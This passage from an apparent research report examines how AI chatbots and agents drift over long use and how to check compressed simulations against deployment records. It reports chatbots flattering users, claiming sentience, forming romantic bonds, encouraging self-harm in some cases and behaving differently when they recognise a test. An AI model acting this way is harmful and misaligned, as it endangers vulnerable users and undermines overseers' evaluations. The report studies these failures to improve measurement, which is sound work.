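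The researchers could use the same saved memories to gather the missing evidence on values. On each of the four days, they could ask the agent for personal advice, as Jain and colleagues did, and count how often it finds fault with the owner. If the agent agrees with the owner more often while the facts in its memory stay intact, the shift does not depend on forgetting. If agreement rises mainly in the memories that have lost the most facts, the two problems may share a cause. The researchers could then restore the lost facts to see whether the agent becomes more critical again.

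## Companion chatbots and long emotional conversations

People use companion chatbots for company, often every day for months, whereas they use an assistant with a memory mainly to get things done. Roughly half the users of Replika, a popular companion app, are in a romantic relationship with their AI companion, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many other people confide in general chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company that earns more when users stay longer has a reason to train its chatbot to increase engagement, which could change the model in ways that don't benefit its users.

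Over a long relationship with a companion chatbot, the user may become lonelier, more dependent or convinced of something false, and the chatbot may become more affectionate or less willing to disagree. Only the chatbot's change counts as drift, but the user's replies help cause it, so a compressed experiment needs a simulated user who changes roughly as a real one would.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

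The best controlled evidence on users comes from a randomised trial by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 981 people talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, non-personal topics or free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

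By the end of the trial, the average participant was slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone had a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and the link was strongest for dependence. Participants chose how long to talk, so long conversations may have made people dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have talked for longer.

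The trial is a limited test of long use. The average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, or about two and a half hours over the month. Nearly three quarters had never used a companion chatbot before. The team first measured dependence after a week, so it missed any changes in the first few days.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,539 people signed up for the trial, so more than half did not finish. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Automated classifiers checked each conversation for signs such as pet names or requests for emotional support. For each user with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that contained each sign.

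For most of these users the line was flat or falling, but for a small group it rose. A no-change forecast would therefore have done well for the typical heavy user but failed for this small group, which matters most. A simulation built around an average user would probably miss them too. Phang and colleagues can't say whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in users' lives caused the increases.

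Neither study provides much evidence about drift in the model. Fang and colleagues classified the chatbot's messages as well as the users', and found, for instance, that text replies were more empathetic than spoken ones. But they compared the three versions with each other, not the first week with the fourth.

### An overnight change at Replika

The record of a change is much clearer for Replika, because its operator abruptly removed erotic roleplay from the app. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* treats the removal as a natural experiment, an outside event that researchers can analyse almost as if they had arranged it. The proposed mechanism is that users sense a break in their companion's identity when its intimate behaviour changes. The paper hypothesises that users feel closer to their companion than to other products, and that losing it causes more grief and a greater decline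 in mental health than losing a voice assistant, a car or a game character.

The company may have adjusted its filters several times after the first update, so even this change has no single clear date. The change came from the operator rather than from months of accumulated conversation, but an analyst with only one user's chat logs could easily mistake it for the companion growing colder towards that user.

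A laboratory could copy the new filter within a day but not the users' loss, because a simulated user who has exchanged 20 messages with a companion has no long relationship to mourn. Instructing the simulated user to grieve would build that reaction into the experiment as an assumption.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

The longest conversations available to outside researchers come from people who say a chatbot harmed them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from 19 such people, many of them from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages and 250 conversations per person. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

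The Stanford-led team defined 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model check every message for each one. The model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time on a sample of 560 messages. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. The chatbot implied that it had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of its messages.

After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was over 50% longer. The claims may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted the claims.

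The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. The results for violent thoughts are less clear, because the paper reports in one passage that the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases and in another that it did so in 17%.

Logs record little of what happened away from the screen. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about their own spirals. Interviews like these can show how a user's life changed, but people who have since recovered may not remember the order of events.

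### Who influenced whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same logs to compare two accounts of how chatbot users become deluded. Many people assume that the chatbot and the user reinforce each other's delusions. The other account is that the user would have become deluded anyway and the chatbot merely echoed the delusion. The researchers labelled every message as endorsing a delusion or not, then fitted a model in which each delusional message raises the odds of further ones. This effect shrinks by a constant proportion with every later message from the side being influenced. For example, a chatbot message's effect on the user shrinks each time the user writes another message.

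| Path of influence | Initial strength | Half-life, in messages by the person or chatbot influenced |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot to its own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

Users therefore had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's own earlier replies kept the delusion going, which is a form of drift through context. If a chatbot endorses a delusion in every reply, the combined effect grows to about four times that of a single reply, because each reply adds to the effect before that of the previous one has faded.

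The model fit the data much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence about the order of events, but it does not establish cause, because a frightening event in the user's life could affect both sides of the conversation. Settling the causal question by having a chatbot encourage some people's delusions would be unethical. Human raters also disagreed with about a third of the labels that marked a user's message as delusional.

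The half-lives imply that an endorsement by the chatbot retains less than 7% of its initial effect after ten replies. If no other process mattered, a short simulation of 20 exchanges would be long enough for the loop to reach full strength. But Mehta and colleagues' model allows only one rate of fading per path, so it can't represent a slower process such as a shared story that grows over weeks.

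### Simulated vulnerable users

Researchers have built several tests in which a language model plays a vulnerable person. The best known is Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech released in August 2025. The open model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who gets carried away by ideas, and talks to the chatbot for 20 turns, each a user message and a reply. The test has 30 of these conversations, on themes such as conspiracies and AI consciousness. GPT-5 scores every reply on four protective behaviours, such as pushing back, and five harmful ones, such as reinforcing a delusion.

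*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) has 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, which escalate in four phases. Its judges score how far a model confirms delusions, enables harm and offers help. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) runs 16-turn conversations with 30 invented people, whose distress follows one of three courses. Each person appears once with a delusion and once without, so the researchers can separate a chatbot's response to the delusion from its response to distress. *AI Psychosis* (2026) bases its simulated users on the Reddit histories of real people, and cautions that a change in delusional language is not a change in belief.

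Scores differ greatly between models. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points on Spiral-Bench, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored only 22.4. But the ranking depends on the simulated person. Tim Hua, in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), found that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but well with personas he had written. He concluded that the model was susceptible to the seeker persona in particular.

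Some newer projects check their own simulations more carefully. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes having experts rate the scenarios, the simulated conversations and the judge's verdicts. These ratings show whether the measurement is stable and plausible, but not whether the simulations match conversations in deployment. *SimAI* (2026) simulates users with psychological network models and finds failures like those experts found by role-play. It leaves open whether the results carry over to natural conversations.

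### The app and the API

Almost all of these tests reach the chatbot through an API, the interface for software developers, while most people use an app. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026) ran 14 Spiral-Bench-style conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through each route. For the app, research assistants pasted every message into ChatGPT by hand. The study used API versions that OpenAI provides so that developers can evaluate the app's models.

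GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. GPT-5 was slightly worse in the app than through the API. In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, and the gap was considerably wider through the API. An API test would therefore have correctly predicted that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o but overestimated how much better it was.

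In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often, but the timing differed. GPT-4o did so most at turn 4, which an average over 20 turns does not show. One API version completely reversed its behaviour between two tests two months apart, probably because of an unannounced update.

Even the app conversations left out much of ordinary use. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to stop one conversation from affecting the next, so the chatbot had no memory of the user. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the individual behaviours.

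### Replaying real spirals

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) compares a compressed test directly with real conversations. It uses 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 of the users. At each user message, a current model wrote the next reply, and a judge checked it for one of 16 behaviours. This is the replay method OpenAI used, applied to real delusional conversations instead of ordinary traffic.

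The researchers also replayed the conversations with GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. If the replay were faithful, its rates should have roughly matched the original ones, but they did not.

| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claims of a bond with the user | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
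| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Help with harming oneself or others | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The replay was too low by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in all four rows. Moore and colleagues expected a gap because they had deliberately picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a second attempt at its worst moments will usually look better even if the model has not changed. The team also suspects that missing system prompts, missing memory and different versions of GPT-4o contributed. About a quarter of the original replies came from unknown models, which also makes the comparison less reliable.

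Replaying GPT-4o on stretches drawn at random from the same logs could separate these causes. If the replayed rates matched the original ones, selection would be the cause. If they stayed lower, something in the deployed product must have made the chatbot worse. The API itself is a less likely explanation if Kirgis and colleagues are right that GPT-4o behaved worse there than in the app.

*DelusionEval* also provides the best evidence that conversation length matters. When the researchers preceded each stretch with 350 more messages of the original conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After they adjusted for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, an extra 100 messages still raised claims of a bond by about six percentage points and delusional content by about four, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

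This is hard to reconcile with the short half-lives in Mehta and colleagues' model, in which a message has practically no influence 100 messages later. A slower process must be involved, perhaps the accumulated fiction of the relationship or a general weakening of safeguards in long contexts. A 20-turn simulation would miss that process.

### Short tests beside long logs

Most of the behaviours that Spiral-Bench scores do appear in the 19 logs.

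| Behaviour | In Spiral-Bench | In the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | scored | more than 70% of chatbot messages |
| Reinforcing a delusion | scored | 28.6% of chatbot messages endorse one |
| Claiming consciousness | scored | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Harmful advice | scored | 9.9% of cases after suicidal thoughts |
| Pushing back | scored | no label |
| Romantic interest | not scored | linked to conversations more than twice as long |

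The overlap between Spiral-Bench and the log study is weaker evidence than it looks. Paech built the benchmark after newspapers had described several delusional spirals, so it may include these behaviours because reporters had already found them. He also co-authored the log study. Romantic interest would have been a better test of whether the benchmark could predict behaviour in the logs, but the benchmark does not score it.

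The two kinds of evidence are also hard to match on timescale. Half of the logged conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so a simulation of 20 turns (40 messages) is longer than the typical chat of a user in a spiral. But some extremely long conversations raised the average to about 82 messages, and each user had about 250 conversations. A single simulation therefore has only about 0.2% as many messages as one of these users exchanged with a chatbot. It also starts with no shared history, whereas some users pasted a ritual text into each new chat to bring back "their" chatbot.

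There is also no ranking of models from real use to compare with Spiral-Bench's. Moore and Anthis's team says its logs contain too little GPT-5 data to establish any difference from GPT-4o. The logs contain hardly any other models, so they can't be used to check DeepSeek-R1-0528's low score. In replayed histories, as in Spiral-Bench, OpenAI's newer models are safer than GPT-4o. But although GPT-5.4 made few claims of a bond in these replays, its rate of emotional reliance in live use was three times what OpenAI's own replay had forecast.

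The simulated user is probably the weakest part of the comparison. Kimi K2, which plays the user, is instructed to become enthusiastic, so the chatbot's replies may have little to do with its slide into delusion. Researchers could check this by labelling simulated conversations with Moore and colleagues' public annotation tool and fitting Mehta and colleagues' model to the labels. If the simulated user responded to the chatbot much less than the 19 users seemed to, the simulation would lack the feedback loop it is meant to test. The check would take little effort, and the team plans to publish the message labels without the text.

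### Training on engagement

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports results from optimising for engagement at Chai Research, which runs a platform for companion chatbots. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' interactions. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies, and the system rejected those with low scores. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the average conversation became up to 70% longer. For a chatbot based on GPT-J 6B, an open model with six billion parameters, user retention rose by more than 30%.

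This method only filters the chatbot's replies, whereas training on thumbs-up clicks changes its weights. Filtering is easier to reproduce because an experimenter can start from GPT-J and add a filter. A retrospective test would measure whether simulated users also talk for longer to the filtered chatbot, and by how much. Conversations of a fixed length, such as Spiral-Bench's, can't show this because the simulated user can't leave. The simulated users would need to be able to get bored and stop, at rates taken from real people.

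Outsiders don't have Chai's reward model or its users' conversations, so they would have to train a substitute on other data. Even if their experiment matched Chai's results, the match would cover only engagement, since longer conversations and better retention don't show whether the chatbot became more flattering or its users more dependent.

If Chai kept the conversations from both groups, it could label them for romantic interest, claims of sentience and sycophancy to see whether the filter made any of these more common. The result would also help to interpret the 19 logs, where romantic messages preceded long conversations for unknown reasons. If the filter favoured romantic replies, that would suggest that such replies keep people talking. If it lengthened conversations without adding romance, the link in the logs would more likely reflect how absorbed those users already were.

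### Who is missing from the logs

The 19 users volunteered because they felt harmed, and Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion. The logs therefore can't show how often a chatbot contributes to a delusion, or how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm. Only four participants gave their age and sex, and the researchers had no medical diagnoses. Each user contributed between 3 and 99 stretches to *DelusionEval*, so one person can heavily influence the results.

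A comparison group would help more than data from another 19 harmed users. Researchers could look for people who used GPT-4o as heavily over the same months without becoming deluded, and label their logs the same way. If the chatbot had been just as sycophantic with them, the difference in outcomes would lie mostly in the users. If it had flattered them less, a simulation would have to reproduce whatever made it behave differently.

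Privacy restricts access to the data needed to test for drift. *DelusionEval* removed names by software and then by hand, which was feasible for stretches of 20 messages but not for the longer contexts, so the longer contexts are not released. Some of the replacement names came with professional titles that look odd in a casual chat, which may give away that the chat is a test. OpenAI went further to protect its heavy voice users and stored only the classifiers' labels, so nobody can replay their conversations.

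Moore and colleagues propose that companies use secure repositories to share anonymised reports with independent researchers, covering both cases of harm and borderline cases in which nobody was harmed. The borderline cases could supply part of the missing comparison group. Until companies share these reports, researchers depend on people willing to hand over months of private conversations.

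## How a sound check would be designed and scored

Even with a long and complete deployment record, researchers need rules for comparing it with a compressed experiment. Drug makers have used such rules for decades. A company can't wait three years to learn whether a tablet will keep that long, so it stores some samples at room temperature and others in a hot, humid cabinet, where they deteriorate faster.

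### Shelf life as a precedent

Stability testing provides evidence on how a medicine's quality changes over time under influences such as heat, humidity and light, according to the European Medicines Agency's web page *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products*. The guideline comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. It merges older guidelines whose American editions date from 1996 to 2004 (Federal Register, 2025). The ICH endorsed a draft in April 2025, which the US Food and Drug Administration then published as *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025). The ICH adopted a final version in November 2026, according to *ICH*, a news page from the trade publisher GMP-Verlag. Some numbers in the final version may differ from those in the draft.

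Under the draft, a company with a new synthetic drug tests at least three batches. It stores samples for 12 months under long-term conditions, such as 25°C and 60% relative humidity, and for six months at 40°C and 75%. If both sets show little or no change, the company can propose a shelf life of up to twice the period covered by the long-term data, but no more than 12 months beyond it. Twelve months of long-term data can support a claim of 24 months. Long-term storage continues after the drug goes on sale, and the company has to check the claim against the new data, which override the prediction if the drug deteriorates sooner than expected.

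In the standard approach, samples kept at 40°C for six months determine how far the company can extend the room-temperature trend. The company does not convert those six months into a number of years. If the hot samples change significantly, for instance if the measured amount of active ingredient shifts by 5%, the company also looks at samples stored at 30°C. If those change significantly too, extrapolation is generally inappropriate under the draft.

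An agent differs from a tablet in ways that weaken the analogy. Heat speeds up reactions that also happen in a cupboard, and the FDA draft assumes that many chemical properties change at a constant rate. We know of no comparable law that links simulated sessions to days of use. Agents may be more like biological medicines such as vaccines. The draft does not use heated samples to set a shelf life for these medicines, and it advises against simple extrapolation because their biological properties may not change at a constant rate. Users' replies also help cause an agent's drift, whereas a tablet does not react to the person who takes it.

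The real record can still supply the early trend, the laboratory run can support a limited extension of that trend, and later entries in the record can test the extension.

### The procedure, step by step

A furniture chain might want to know how often its new refund agent will break company policy after four months. All the figures in this example are invented.

The team starts by choosing a simulated agent and a real one, which should have the same model version, instructions, tools and memory system. The real system should also have a dated log of changes and a count of messages per day. Before running anything, the team writes down the differences it can't remove, such as simulated customers who never phone the shop.

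The team then fixes the definition of an improper refund, the grading instructions and the exact version of any model that applies them. It also fixes the dates of the comparison, the baselines and the scoring rule, and stores all this in a public registry with a timestamp. Williams and colleagues used the Open Science Framework for this. The grader can drift too, so at the end the team should have it regrade a sample of conversations from the first week. If the grades differ, the grader has changed.

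The team can't yet forecast a date because it doesn't know how many laboratory sessions correspond to a month in the shop, but it can freeze the laboratory curve and the rule for converting it to shop time. In the simulation, the share of improper refunds rises from 2% at the start to 3% after 25 sessions, 4.5% after 50, 7% after 75 and 10% after 100.

The team next opens only the first 30 days of the real record. In that time the real rate has also risen from 2% to 3%, so 25 sessions correspond to 30 days, or 1.2 days per session. The team uses this conversion to forecast the rates for days 60, 90 and 120, and registers the forecasts before opening the rest of the record.

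| | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory forecast | 4.5% | 7% | 10% |
| No change since day 30 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Straight line through the first 30 days | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Real rate | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The no-change baseline is 3%, not the first day's 2%, because the laboratory forecast also uses the first month's data. The straight line is a second baseline, and it requires no experiment. If the laboratory curve were also straight, the conversion would make it identical to this line, and the experiment would add nothing to the shop's own first-month records. The experiment contributes the curve's shape, so the team should score the forecast where it departs from the line.

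The precision of the conversion depends on the early data. If the shop estimated its 3% from 400 requests, the standard error would be about 0.85 percentage points. Moving the estimate by one standard error either way would equate 30 days with anywhere from 4 to 39 laboratory sessions, and the forecast for day 120 could be 2.6% or well over 10%. With 40,000 requests, the range for day 120 would narrow to roughly 9% to 11%. If the record stays flat for the first month, the team can't calculate a conversion, because any small enough number of sessions per day would fit. It would then have to take the conversion from another deployment or wait for more data.

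The team could also measure time in messages, rewritten notes or hours instead of sessions. It can safely try several units on the first 30 days of records, as long as it picks one before looking at the records from day 31 onward. But agreement between the experiment and the records over those 30 days is not evidence for the experiment, because the team chose how to convert experiment time to real time so that the two would agree.

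Under the drug makers' rule of doubling, a month of data would justify a forecast only to day 60. A stricter team could register the day 60 forecast as its main test and later forecasts as exploratory, then extend the horizon as the record grows.

### Scoring direction, size and timing

To score direction, the team counts how often the experiment correctly predicted a rise or a fall. Suppose it gets eight of ten behaviours right. If each prediction were a coin toss, there would be 1,024 equally likely outcomes, of which 45 have exactly eight right, 10 have nine and 1 has all ten. The probability of doing at least this well by guessing is therefore 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. With nine right, it would be about 1.1%.

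Coin tosses are the right comparison only if rises and falls are about equally common. If most behaviours get worse over time and seven of the ten rose, a forecaster who always predicts a rise would get seven right without running an experiment. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least eight of ten right.

OpenAI's replay study passes this check in the categories that its older test set also covers. Over three releases, 14 of 27 rates rose, so always predicting a rise would have been right 14 times. The replay predicted the direction of change correctly for 20 rates and the older test set for 16. Random guessing would do at least as well as the replay about 1% of the time, and at least as well as the older test set 22% of the time. The counts include the small changes that the study's headline figures leave out.

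Forecasts of the size of drift should be scored by factor error, which is the larger of the forecast and observed values divided by the smaller. In the furniture chain's forecast for day 120, the factor error is 10/8, or 1.25, for the laboratory experiment, 8/6, or 1.33, for a straight-line forecast, and 2.67 for a forecast of no change. The experiment clearly beats the no-change baseline, but the straight line achieves most of the same improvement.

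A rate of zero makes the factor error infinite. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a case to the count and one to the number of trials. If a simulation finds no improper refunds in 1,000 requests, the forecast becomes 0.5/1,001, or about 0.05%. If the real shop has three improper refunds in 1,000 requests, the same adjustment gives a rate of about 0.35%, and the factor error is 7.

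Factor errors are easy to read but awkward for statistical tests, so the same team tested its hypotheses with a different score. For a forecast rate p and K bad replies among N, the score is −(K·log p + (N − K)·log(1 − p))/N, where lower is better. Forecasting the true rate gives the best expected score, so exaggerating doesn't help. If 80 of 1,000 refunds around day 120 were improper, the laboratory forecast would score 0.281, the straight-line forecast 0.282 and the no-change forecast 0.309. That result would be only about 2.4 times as probable under the laboratory forecast as under the straight line, far too little to choose between them.

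To score timing, the team compares the dates on which the forecast and the real rate cross a threshold. If the chain would withdraw the agent at 5%, the laboratory forecast crosses on about day 66 and the real rate on day 75, assuming steady change between the measurements. The straight line crosses on day 90. The laboratory forecast is therefore nine days early and the straight line 15 days late. The no-change forecast never crosses, and the team can score it as at least 45 days late because the comparison ends on day 120.

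The registration has to state the threshold and how long the rate must stay above it, since one bad week can push the rate over. The choice of threshold matters a great deal, as Rath's two thresholds showed.

### Agreement needs a margin

Researchers often claim that a simulation matches reality because the two do not differ significantly, but a team can make that result more likely by collecting less data. If 5 of 50 simulated requests and 2 of 50 real ones lead to improper refunds, the simulated rate is two and a half times the real one, yet the difference is not significant (p is about 0.24).

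In an equivalence test, the team states in advance the largest difference it would tolerate, called the margin, and claims agreement only if the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie inside the margin, which limits the risk of a false claim of agreement to 5%. The table uses a margin of one percentage point.

| Requests on each side | Simulated rate | Real rate | Difference in points (90% interval) | Significant difference? | Agreement shown? |
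|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 4% | 6 (−2.3 to 14.3) | no | no |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 4% | 0.5 (−1.0 to 2.0) | no | no |
| 20,000 | 4.5% | 4% | 0.5 (0.2 to 0.8) | yes | yes |

With 20,000 requests, the difference between the rates is statistically significant but within the margin, so the simulation's error is real but too small to matter to the furniture chain. With 1,000 requests, the estimated difference is the same, but the sample is too small to decide either way.

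The margin should come from the decision the forecast has to support, and it has to be smaller than the shift the experiment is meant to predict. The real rate rose from 3% on day 30 to 4% on day 60, so with a margin of two percentage points, a forecast of no change would also pass. For rare behaviours, a ratio works better as a margin than a difference in percentage points. For example, the team could require the interval for the ratio of the forecast rate to the real rate to lie between 1/1.5 and 1.5.

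### Many conversations, one history

Large samples can mislead in a different way. OpenAI checked its GPT-5.4 forecasts against about 700,000 live conversations. A behaviour that occurs in 200 of every 100,000 replies would turn up about 1,400 times in such a sample, and the standard error would be under 3% of the rate. But that precision applies only to one model over two weeks. The next deployment will have different users, instructions and news events, and the sample can't show how much those differences matter.

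Suppose the rate varies between otherwise similar deployments with a standard deviation of 30%. The relative uncertainty about the typical rate is then √((0.3² + s²)/D), where D is the number of deployments and s is the relative sampling error within each. A single deployment with 700,000 conversations leaves an uncertainty of 30%. Four deployments with 7,000 conversations each reduce it to 20% with 4% as much data. A researcher with one deployment also can't check whether the 30% is right.

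Counting behaviours instead of conversations does not solve the problem. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2, the replay predicted a fall in all nine of the categories it shares with the older test set, and six fell. These nine predictions may be closer to a single prediction that the new model would be safer in general.

The same concern applies to the test that Williams and colleagues used to compare the replay with its baselines. They calculated the difference in score for each category, then reversed the signs in every possible combination. The p-value is the share of combinations in which the replay's advantage is at least as large as the one observed. The test treats each category as an independent trial. If a single fault in the test environment lowered ten forecasts at once, the result would look more certain than it was.

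The drug rules account for variation between batches by requiring three of them. When the batches differ too much for the company to pool their data, the shelf life may not exceed the shortest that any batch supports. An operator could similarly start three or more agents with the same setup but separate memories, and have each serve different customers. A forecast for the typical agent would be scored against their average, while a safety limit would have to hold for the worst of them. Each owner's personal assistant already has its own history, though an update to the shared model would still reach all of them on the same day.

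### When operators step in

Operators patch, correct or roll back an agent that goes wrong, as OpenAI did in April 2025, so the record rarely shows the outcome predicted from an unattended laboratory run.

Drug makers have a mild form of this problem. The FDA draft asks them to report any departure from the storage conditions that lasts more than 24 hours and to assess its effect. But a storage cabinet fails for reasons unrelated to the state of the tablets, whereas operators step in because the agent is getting worse. Leaving out repaired agents therefore makes agents as a whole look better than they are.

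For example, a laboratory might predict that six of ten agents will pass the 5% threshold within 60 days. In the shops, managers reset five agents on day 40 after complaints, and one of the other five passes the threshold. Leaving out the reset agents gives a rate of one in five. But without the resets, the rate could have been anywhere from one in ten, if none of the reset agents would have passed, to six in ten, if all of them would have. The laboratory's forecast lies within that range, but so do most other forecasts.

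One remedy is to predict managers' resets too. The team changes the predicted event to "the agent passes 5% or a manager resets it", which the record always shows. The simulation must then include a manager who follows the same rule as the real ones, such as resetting the agent after three complaints in a week. This works only if the real managers have a rule and mostly keep to it. It also tests the agent and its supervision together, so an error in one can hide an error in the other.

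The operator could also save a copy of the agent just before each reset and let it keep running in a sandbox, where it can't send money or messages to anyone. The copy shows roughly how the agent would have behaved without the reset, but its later customers have to be simulated, as with Andon Labs' copied histories. For a harmless behaviour, such as replies that grow longer, the operator could instead leave a few real agents alone until the end of the test. It could not do that with an agent that encourages self-harm.

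When interventions are too frequent for a long forecast, as when a shop's owners keep changing its setup, the team can still split the record at each change and forecast only to the next one. The team can use these short stretches to test the early part of a laboratory curve, but not to test whether drift speeds up in the fourth month.

### When the outcome is already known

The outcome of a retrospective test is already known, so its designers can tune the simulation to match it, knowingly or not. If each plausible setup has a 20% chance of producing the known shift by accident, a team that tries ten independent setups has an 89% chance that at least one will produce it. If the team publishes only that one, the simulation looks like a successful reproduction. The paper should therefore report how many setups the team tried, including the results of those that failed.

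A better protection is to hold some events back. An operator with a dozen past shifts in agent behavior in its logs could give a research team six to develop its method on and withhold the other six until the method is final. Many companies probably have records of smaller shifts that never reached the press. These are more useful than famous failures because the researchers can't know how they ended.

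The test also needs quiet periods, in which no shift occurred but which otherwise resemble the periods with shifts. The other GPT-4o updates would serve this purpose for the April one. If a method raised the alarm for all four known shifts but also for nine of 12 quiet periods, nine of its 13 alarms would be false.

Blinding helps with the parts that people have to judge. A colleague who takes no further part can cut the record into two-week stretches, remove dates and model names, and shuffle the stretches, so that the analyst who grades them doesn't know which contain the incident. The person who builds the simulation should get only a description of the deployment as it stood the day before the incident. Blinding doesn't work on people who already know about the incident from the news, which is one more reason to prefer obscure events.

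Language models may also already know about famous events, which can distort a simulation of them. A recent model that plays a ChatGPT user in April 2025 may complain about flattery because its training data contained the complaints. The model under test may recognise the scenario, realise it is being tested and behave unusually well. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 1.2% of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% of live conversations.

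The simplest safeguard is to use models whose training data ends before the event, if they are still available. Otherwise the team can run the scenario twice, once with the real details and once with an invented company, product and dates. If the shift appears only in the original version, the models are probably repeating news coverage from their training data. If it appears in both, press coverage is a less likely explanation, though a model could still recognise the events. A third version could change the cause, for instance by removing the user-feedback signal from the fictional company's update. If the simulation still produces the same flattery, it has reproduced the outcome but not the mechanism behind it.
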